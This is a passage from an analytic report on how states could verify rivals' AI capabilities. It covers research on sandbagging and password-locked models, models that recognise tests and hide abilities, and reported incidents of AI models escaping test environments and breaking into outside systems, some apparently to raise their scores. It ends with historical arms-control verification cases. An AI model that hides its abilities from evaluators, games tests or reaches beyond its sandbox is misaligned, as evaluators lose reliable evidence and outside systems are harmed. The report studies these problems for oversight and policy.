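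This approach has at least four weaknesses. One is that it needs good examples. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the examples came from a stronger model, but if a rival's model can do something that no other model can, no outsider can write a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues found that wrong answers, or ones the model could not imitate well, left part of the ability hidden no matter how many they used. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success, such as checking that a program runs or an attack works, but the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward.

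Some locks also resist training. On the harder lock, Le and colleagues recovered no more than 19% with fine-tuning, although the password still unlocked the ability. A method that works on one lock may not work on another. In its summary, *The Elicitation Game* recommends training a model not to refuse when good examples are unavailable, but this had no effect on Taylor and colleagues' hiding models.

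Results can also vary greatly between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned a model that they had merely instructed to fail, its average score on school science questions was 77%, with a spread of 32 points either way across five runs. A tester who ran the training once might have seen almost complete recovery or very little.

The last and most troubling weakness, which Ryd and colleagues found, is that a model able to distinguish training from normal use can perform well during training and then hide its capabilities again.

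### Do artificial test models resemble real ones?

A model trained to hide an ability is a fair stand-in for one that a hostile state has doctored. Taylor and colleagues say their game represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. A model trained this way is a weaker guide to one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. The latter might reveal the deception in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and resist efforts to expose it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that arises naturally.

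Most of the evidence concerns fairly small models answering questions with known answers. Le and colleagues' method transferred well between subjects. Using recordings made on school science, it recovered about 90% of hidden knowledge relevant to weapons. But it failed when the model had learned to hide knowledge in a different way, and they have not tested it on natural sandbagging. Even Finke and colleagues' resistant model only follows a rule to withhold, with no larger aim.

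Researchers can calculate these high recovery rates because they made the lock and therefore know the model's honest score. A foreign evaluator doesn't know that score. If a treatment raises a stolen model's hacking score from 20% to 45%, the evaluator can't tell whether it has recovered all of the hidden capability or less than a third of it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can hide its capabilities without a password if it can detect that somebody is testing it. Volkswagen cheated in much the same way, with diesel cars that kept their emissions low during official tests. Taylor and colleagues cite studies showing that frontier models can recognise an evaluation, behave differently during one and imitate a less capable system. Sandbagging requires these abilities, but a model that has them does not necessarily use them to hide anything.

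The combination is easy to produce deliberately. Le and colleagues rewarded a small model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt indicated a test, and varied the wording so that it could not rely on one phrase. The model then scored 85% on ordinary questions but 4% when the prompt indicated a test with a phrase absent from its training. Their activation method recovered 99% of the difference, but it failed in three out of four cases when they trained models to write free text instead of choosing a letter.

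Recognising a test can also lead a model to cheat, which can make testers overestimate its skill at the intended task. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped from their test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the models did this to get a higher score. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded.

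A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder for a foreign state to evaluate than for its developer. The developer can build realistic tests from its customers' requests and its own staff's work, while a state that has stolen the weights has to guess what normal use looks like. The state can disguise its tests as everyday tasks, or try to change the activations so that the model behaves as if it were in normal use, as Hua and colleagues did in 2025 with a model that recognised evaluations. But an evaluator who doesn't know which cues the model responds to can't be sure that either measure has worked.

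A negative result is weaker evidence if the model may be recognising the tests. Suppose analysts think a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability to carry out some attack, and their tests would reveal the ability nine times out of ten if it existed. If the model fails the tests, the chance that it has the ability falls to 9%. If possible recognition means the tests would reveal the ability only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%. In either case, a genuine success would show that the model has the ability.

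Testers could reduce the uncertainty about a model's capability with the developer's records, especially the scores its staff obtained with their own tools, but the weights do not contain those records.

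## Insiders, leaks and disclosures about unreleased models

A developer's staff know an unreleased model's internal test scores, the methods used to produce it, what colleagues use it for and what the company plans to train next. A foreign state can learn some of this from spies and whistleblowers, and some from the company's own disclosures.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The best-documented gap between public and internal models appears in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which described an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to publish.

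The size of the gap depends on the test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But Mythos Preview, a model similar to Mythos 5, scored 54.8%. The research score therefore seems to vary by a few points between comparable models, and Model 2's true lead may be closer to eight points than twelve. An outsider who tested only Mythos 5 would have judged Anthropic's general level about right but underestimated its ability to automate research.

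Developers sometimes delay releasing a model because they worry about what it can do. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical hacking ability. During such a delay, tests of public models are least informative about the skill that caused the concern, which is also the one a rival government most wants to measure.

Leaving out internal models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 1.9 estimate has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase is small compared with the uncertainty.

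### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips allegedly went to data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, passed an inspection by server companies, and were then sent to China in pieces. Nvidia disputed the report.

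A senior American government official backed the central claim on 23 February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and the model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the government knew any of this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

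DeepSeek published the weights of the model, V4, and they contain evidence about the chips DeepSeek used. Before training, a program fills a model with random starting values, and their pattern depends partly on the kind of chip that generates them. Training changes the values but leaves traces of the pattern. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (November 2026), Will DePue describes searching about six trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for ones that reproduce these traces.

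Both versions of DeepSeek's V4 matched Blackwell, while its V3, from December 2024, matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In a search that large, the best match produced by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. For each of the six models DePue matched to Blackwell, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

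This is strong evidence about which chip created the starting values. It is reasonable to infer that the same chips did the training, though DePue doesn't treat that as proven. The weights don't show where the chips were. In July 2026, the American government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and had also rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If DeepSeek had rented its Blackwells abroad, V4 would carry the same trace, and the official would have been wrong about Inner Mongolia.

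| Point | The claim in February | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Blackwell | Strong support from the published weights |
| Place | Probably Inner Mongolia | None from the weights |
| Distillation | Probable, from four American companies | The same government repeated the accusation in September |
| Release | "As soon as next week" | April 2026 |
| Number of chips | Not stated | About 2,000–2,500, by Unemployment Labs' estimate |
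| Ability | Not stated | CAISI measured it in May |

The release forecast was the weakest part. V4 came out at least three weeks after the week that Reuters named. But "as soon as" allows for delay, and it is unclear from the story whether the date came from the official.

The claim about DeepSeek's advanced chips gave no information about what the model could do. A reader in February might have inferred from it that DeepSeek was about to catch up, but CAISI later put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. The tip was still useful. Supplying V4's estimated training compute in 75 days would take about 4,300 H100s at 35% utilisation. Those chips would draw less than 6 MW, which is too little for a satellite search to detect reliably. Unless they were in a larger complex, a person or a document may have been the only likely source of early warning.

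### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, outsiders had good information about the company's hardware but still misjudged the result. DeepSeek had published V3 the month before and disclosed that it trained the model on 2,048 chips. Its stated chip-hours imply about 57 days of training, so foreign analysts could estimate the size of a DeepSeek training run without spying. They couldn't tell how much the company's next round of work would improve its models' abilities, though an employee with R1's internal test scores could have told them. DeepSeek's developers attributed the improvement partly to better algorithms.

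There is little public evidence that R1 was an intelligence failure, though people often cite it as one. AI Frontiers says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence agencies, and it relies on a passage in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. The Cipher Brief reported that senior policymakers of the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", and inferred that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. That is plausible, but policymakers can also be surprised because they ignored a warning or never received it, and some may have found it convenient to profess surprise. Although the policymakers' surprise is fairly well attested, the agencies' failure will remain a guess unless someone publishes what the agencies wrote beforehand.

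### What invited reviewers learn

Intelligence from spies is rarely made public, so the best public evidence of how useful inside access is comes from reviewers whom companies let in. METR's reviewers have used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, for example in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the August report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version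 led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So an analyst with only the public version would probably have overrated the company's controls, and access to a single document made that difference. But the reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so their agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring than it sounds, just as a clean test result means little if the model may have recognised the test.

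Anthropic's public report included bad news as well as good. It disclosed that filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described as the report's most serious revelation.

METR got much more information in its next engagement, from 12 August to 29 October. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also supplied figures on training compute in each field, test scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. The forecasts give evidence about plans, which counting chips cannot provide.

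Anthropic's private wording also differed from its public wording on how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. Based on the private data, METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it still agreed that catastrophic risk was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

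After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had not asked to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Those records can be incomplete even if no one lies. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An employee who answered a spy's question honestly at the end of July would therefore have undercounted the incidents.

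### Honest mistakes, hearsay and motive

An insider can also report an accurate number that measures the wrong thing. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people can prepare experiments much faster and still have to wait for a training run or find that the idea fails. An agent who passed on the poll result would have reported the staff's opinion correctly but given a foreign government a greatly exaggerated view of the company's progress. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already criticised Anthropic's February report, which based a judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

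Hearsay makes one source look like several. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. That report would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent report of equal quality would raise it to 94%. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. The official who spoke to Reuters may have had separate intelligence on DeepSeek's chips or may have heard from the same people as The Information. The official kept the source secret, so outsiders could not tell whether 80% or 94% was closer to correct.

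The official also spoke during a dispute in Washington about whether to let Chinese companies buy H200 chips. Two former White House officials promptly used the news to argue against such sales. A political motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false, and the point that outsiders could check held up. Defectors may also exaggerate what they know to make themselves valuable, and a whistleblower with a grievance may see only the worst of a former employer.

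A rival can also plant false information. AI Frontiers expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, though one that wants to deter or impress might exaggerate it. A claim that names a chip, a site and a date is easier to test than a claim that a laboratory has "something much better". This is one reason to press a source for physical details even when the main aim is to learn what a model can do.

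Invited reviewers have a different problem, which is that they depend on the company they review. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A company would be unlikely to have close ties with inspectors from a rival state, but for the same reason it would show them less.

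### When verification helps the competitor

The evidence that best shows how quickly a laboratory is advancing may also help others catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

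Redaction caused far less trouble when METR studied a different subject, the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might operate beyond the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This suggests that companies can share evidence about control more easily than evidence about how they improve models, although two studies are too few to establish a rule.

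A spy can't easily separate evidence of what a model can do from the methods used to build it. A document that lists an unreleased model's scores may also describe the training method behind them, and a government that stole it to check an agreement could pass the method to its own laboratories. AI Frontiers describes a fine line between the two uses. The target can't know which use the thief intends and will probably assume the worse one, tighten its security and perhaps retaliate.

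The United States would learn less from insiders and leaks than China would. In 2025 AI Frontiers judged that American laboratories had lax security and that Chinese ones were much harder to infiltrate, partly because China's government faces fewer limits on watching its own people. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which offsets some of this difference, but only for the models they choose to publish.

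METR's arrangement offers one way around the problem, because a third party sees the sensitive evidence and publishes only its conclusions. METR acknowledges that readers then have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Rival governments would have to accept the same reliance on a third party in a matter of national security, and agree on who that third party should be.

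## What earlier arms control could detect and what it could not

Rival governments have checked each other's weapons for more than half a century, and they often saw an event clearly while knowing little about the weapon behind it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws on that record for guidance on AI and expects similar difficulties in covering both companies and governments, protecting secrets, and accounting for a whole country's stock of dual-use (civilian and military) equipment. But states gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, so they were probably less willing to accept burdensome checks than they had been for nuclear weapons.

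### Nuclear tests and the local rock

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size. Measuring its yield was harder. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the calculation. The analyst first works out a magnitude:

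m = log₁₀(A / T) + C

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the P wave (the fastest seismic wave), T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and C corrects for distance. A second formula links the magnitude to the yield q in kilotons:

m = a + b × log₁₀ q + bias correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American analysts took theirs from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The bias correction must allow for that difference. The United States had seen how much local rock matters when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965 and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

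*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, estimated that an explosion of a given yield registers 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher at the Soviet test site than at the Nevada site. If magnitude rises by about 0.8 units for each tenfold increase in yield, a typical published value, ignoring this difference would make a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of 360 to 470 kilotons.

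When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service reported Soviet tests well above it. The following year, the service's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Lawful tests near the limit could therefore still look like violations. Critics thought the correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adjusted readings of about 300 kilotons until they fell within the limit, instead of challenging Moscow. During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

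About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment reported that roughly as many American tests appeared to break the limit when analysts applied the same methods. Some high readings are inevitable, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it.

Officials also misread the random error. Seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300, treating the whole range as room to cheat. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at over 600. If the errors are independent, the chance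 that three such tests would all be measured at 150 or less is about one in 64,000. A wrong bias correction is more dangerous because it shifts every reading in the same direction, so a country that knew about it could rely on it to cheat.

### What on-site measurement added

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield, to within a factor of about 1.3. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. During a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX reportedly measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic stations measured the same test at 140 kilotons.

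On-site measurement probably helped most by improving the seismic method. Once analysts had independently measured the yield of an explosion in Kazakhstan, they could correct the seismic formula for estimating the yields of other tests there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reported that this calibration, together with better geological knowledge and new methods of analysis, had lowered American estimates of past Soviet yields. The committee ruled out major violations but could not exclude a few slight ones.

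New rules agreed that year let each side inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and take its own measurements of any test above 50 kilotons. To hide a 300-kiloton test, a state would have needed to muffle it in an enormous cavity, which would have taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have no such access to North Korea, and Asia Times reports that published estimates for its 2017 test ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons.

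Even from an exact yield, a rival can learn little about the weapons a state has deployed, such as a warhead's weight and reliability or the accuracy of the missile that carries it. Because the 150-kiloton limit took effect almost two years after the signing, both sides were free to test larger designs first. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had used the interval to collect the data it needed for several new strategic warheads, and that it assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. A state could therefore keep every later test under 150 kilotons and still deploy more powerful warheads.

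For an AI observer, training compute is like seismic magnitude, and the developer's training recipe is like the local rock. A formula fitted to one developer's models can be badly wrong for another's, as the Nevada formula was in Alaska. But the rock at a test site stays the same, so its calibration remains valid from one test to the next, while a developer can change its recipe with every model. The errors are also much larger for AI. Seismologists were arguing over a factor of two or three, whereas Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in how efficiently language models had used their compute.

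### Counting missiles by type

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that satellites made this possible. Similar talks failed in 1964, when satellite surveillance was not yet good enough to check compliance.

Satellite photographs showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing MIRVs, sets of warheads that ride on one missile and strike separate targets. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, MIRVs would take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new launchers. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* gives the lack of limits on MIRVs as a main reason SALT I failed to slow the build-up.

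SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with the problem through a counting rule. A launcher counted as carrying MIRVs if its owner had developed and tested that type of launcher for them, regardless of what was in a particular silo (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project). The table compares the treaty's limits with the numbers the United States declared on the day of signing, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

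| Category | SALT II limit | American total, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers counted as having MIRVs | 820 | 550 |
| Land-based and submarine launchers counted as having MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 |
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, later 2,250 | 2,283 |

The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries largely observed its limits for several years. START I, from 1991, extended the idea to warheads. For each existing missile type, the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor uses a number of warheads that the parties had written into a memorandum. The total is then

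counted warheads = sum over all types of (missiles of that type × agreed warheads per missile)

If the agreed number for a type is ten, 100 missiles count as 1,000 warheads, even if each of them carries only three.

A rule like this replaces something the verifier can't see with an assumption both sides accept. The assumption will be wrong about some missiles, but everyone knows what counts as a breach. It also had a physical basis in flight tests, which the other side could watch, partly by intercepting telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back. SALT II prohibited each side from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had already carried in a flight test, and few generals would want to rely on an arrangement of warheads that had never flown.

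A compute threshold is a similar counting rule, since it treats every training run above a certain size as a concern, whatever the resulting model can do. But it rests on a weaker assumption. A missile can lift only so much weight, and adding warheads normally required a flight test that the other side could observe, whereas a developer can improve a finished model with post-training or better agent software and test the result indoors. The count is also less meaningful because the weights from one training run can be copied to any number of machines.

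### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a tank of bacteria is legal can therefore depend on what its owner intends to do with it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The convention has no standing inspection system, partly because companies and governments worried about exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

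The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did medical research. Western intelligence services could photograph its institutes and factories, but the pictures couldn't show what the equipment inside was for.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some independent scientists found the official explanation plausible. In 1994, after the Soviet collapse had made fieldwork in the city possible, Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. This strong evidence of an airborne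 release largely settled the matter, but no one could infer the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from the outbreak alone.

Western governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation's work. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with purely civilian work, including aerosol test chambers. Their hosts still denied having an offensive programme, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

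Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and fermenters, because they are conspicuous like silos but, like fermenters, can do both civilian and military work. A big pretraining run is easier to recognise than a germ weapons programme because it draws power in a regular pattern. Training a model for one dangerous skill is more like the Soviet germ weapons programme, since it may need few machines and could look to an inspector like ordinary commercial work.

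### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. Its analysts concluded that Iraq wanted to use them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The order was real, and the alloy was suitable for centrifuges.

Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, with walls more than three millimetres thick, about three times as thick as the rotor walls in the suspected design. Their dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 recorded this dissent, but its main text treated the tubes as important evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported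 in March 2003 that it had found no sign of any use except rockets. The United States invaded Iraq that month. American investigators later concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and found no revived nuclear programme.

If Iraq wanted rockets in any case, it was about as likely to order the tubes without a nuclear programme as with one, so the order should have changed the estimate very little. But analysts also remembered missing an earlier programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which then concentrated on declared sites. Coe and Vaynman write that by 2002 the American conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had proved so good at hiding its programmes, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts, and their earlier failure made them more likely to infer a programme that did not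 exist.

Analysts could make the same mistake with a rival's chips. An order for 100,000 AI chips is better evidence of AI work than the tubes were of enrichment, because the chips have few other uses on that scale, but it is still weak evidence of a forbidden training run. Engineers could at least compare the tubes with rockets and rotors, whereas the same chips can be used for either training or inference.

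### Enough to verify, little enough to stay safe

Inspectors could in principle have shown that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed them because full access would have endangered Saddam Hussein. To be certain, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question his Special Security Office, which guarded him and had hidden Iraq's past weapons programmes. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

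Coe and Vaynman generalise this into a theory of why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but whatever else it reveals may help the monitoring side in a war or an arms race. With the discounting of future gains left out, their condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

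Suppose that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect it at least 33% of the time. The required detection rate rises to 59% if the chance of success is 15%. States that can arm quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, which is discouraging for a technology that advances as fast as AI.

Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to verify an arms control agreement. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

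Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring side learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible.

Better inspection methods can sometimes increase the range of agreements both sides can accept. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own secret factories. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether an outgoing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

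Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large, slow plants. Turning it into bombs is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise, so checking compliance requires access to many military sites. Limits on large training runs are closer to the ban on production, while limits on capability are closer to the ban on making bombs. Evidence about capability also tends to be found alongside a developer's most valuable secrets, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

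### Objections to the theory

Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for the slow progress towards a full nuclear test ban. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about verification as an excuse. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The Reagan administration rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. The stations would have stood on Soviet soil, so fear of losing American secrets doesn't explain the rejection well.

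Coe and Vaynman reply to such objections that domestic opponents can exploit doubts about verification only because the inspections that would resolve those doubts are too intrusive. The Senate committee's warning that Soviet inspectors in Nevada might spy on American weapons programmes gives this some support. But their reply does not explain why a government would turn down cheap and fairly harmless data.

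In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several aims, including disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side. A state that expects to win the race may therefore refuse a deal even if it is easy to verify and poses no danger to the state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by negotiation. Their argument is less convincing for AI if the leader expects a lasting monopoly, because no rival is likely to agree to one. Daley accepts that such a leader would have little reason to join even a modest agreement to declare large training runs.

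The model also assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never report cheating that didn't happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, though a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. The assumption is a serious limitation for AI, because workload classifiers have already produced many false alarms in tests, and both the seismic dispute and the Iraq case show that mistaken accusations can persist for a long time.

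A trusted third party could in theory remove the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams there. Daley adds that better analysis can make harmless data dangerous. For example, a series of compliance reports, combined with power data and satellite images, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that fears this will share less, and the other side will then have more doubts and ask for more access.

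Baker is more hopeful. The strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted, though an undiscovered violation would not appear in that record. Baker thinks that secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect AI chips could reduce the fear of spying to a level that states accepted when almost all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants. This optimism applies to large training runs on specialised chips, not to measuring what the models can do.

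The best systems for verifying nuclear agreements all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the network that now detects nuclear explosions. Verification of AI training may have less time to mature, because developers can change their training methods in a few months.

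## Agreements that limit chips, compute and training runs

SALT I limited missile launchers because each side could count the other's. An AI agreement could limit chips or data centres in much the same way. Governments could also limit the compute used in one training run, or halt large runs, but they would need more access to each other's sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study from the American research organisation RAND, breaks verification into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that the computing work a state declares really took place, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no hidden data centres. The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that cheats will pick whichever check is easiest to evade.

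The study proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Using several layers makes detection more likely. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff who are willing to talk, so if one fails, the other may well fail too.

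### Caps on chips or data centres

A hardware cap is the easiest of these limits to check, because verifiers only have to count machines and look for hidden ones. They don't need to know what the machines are doing.

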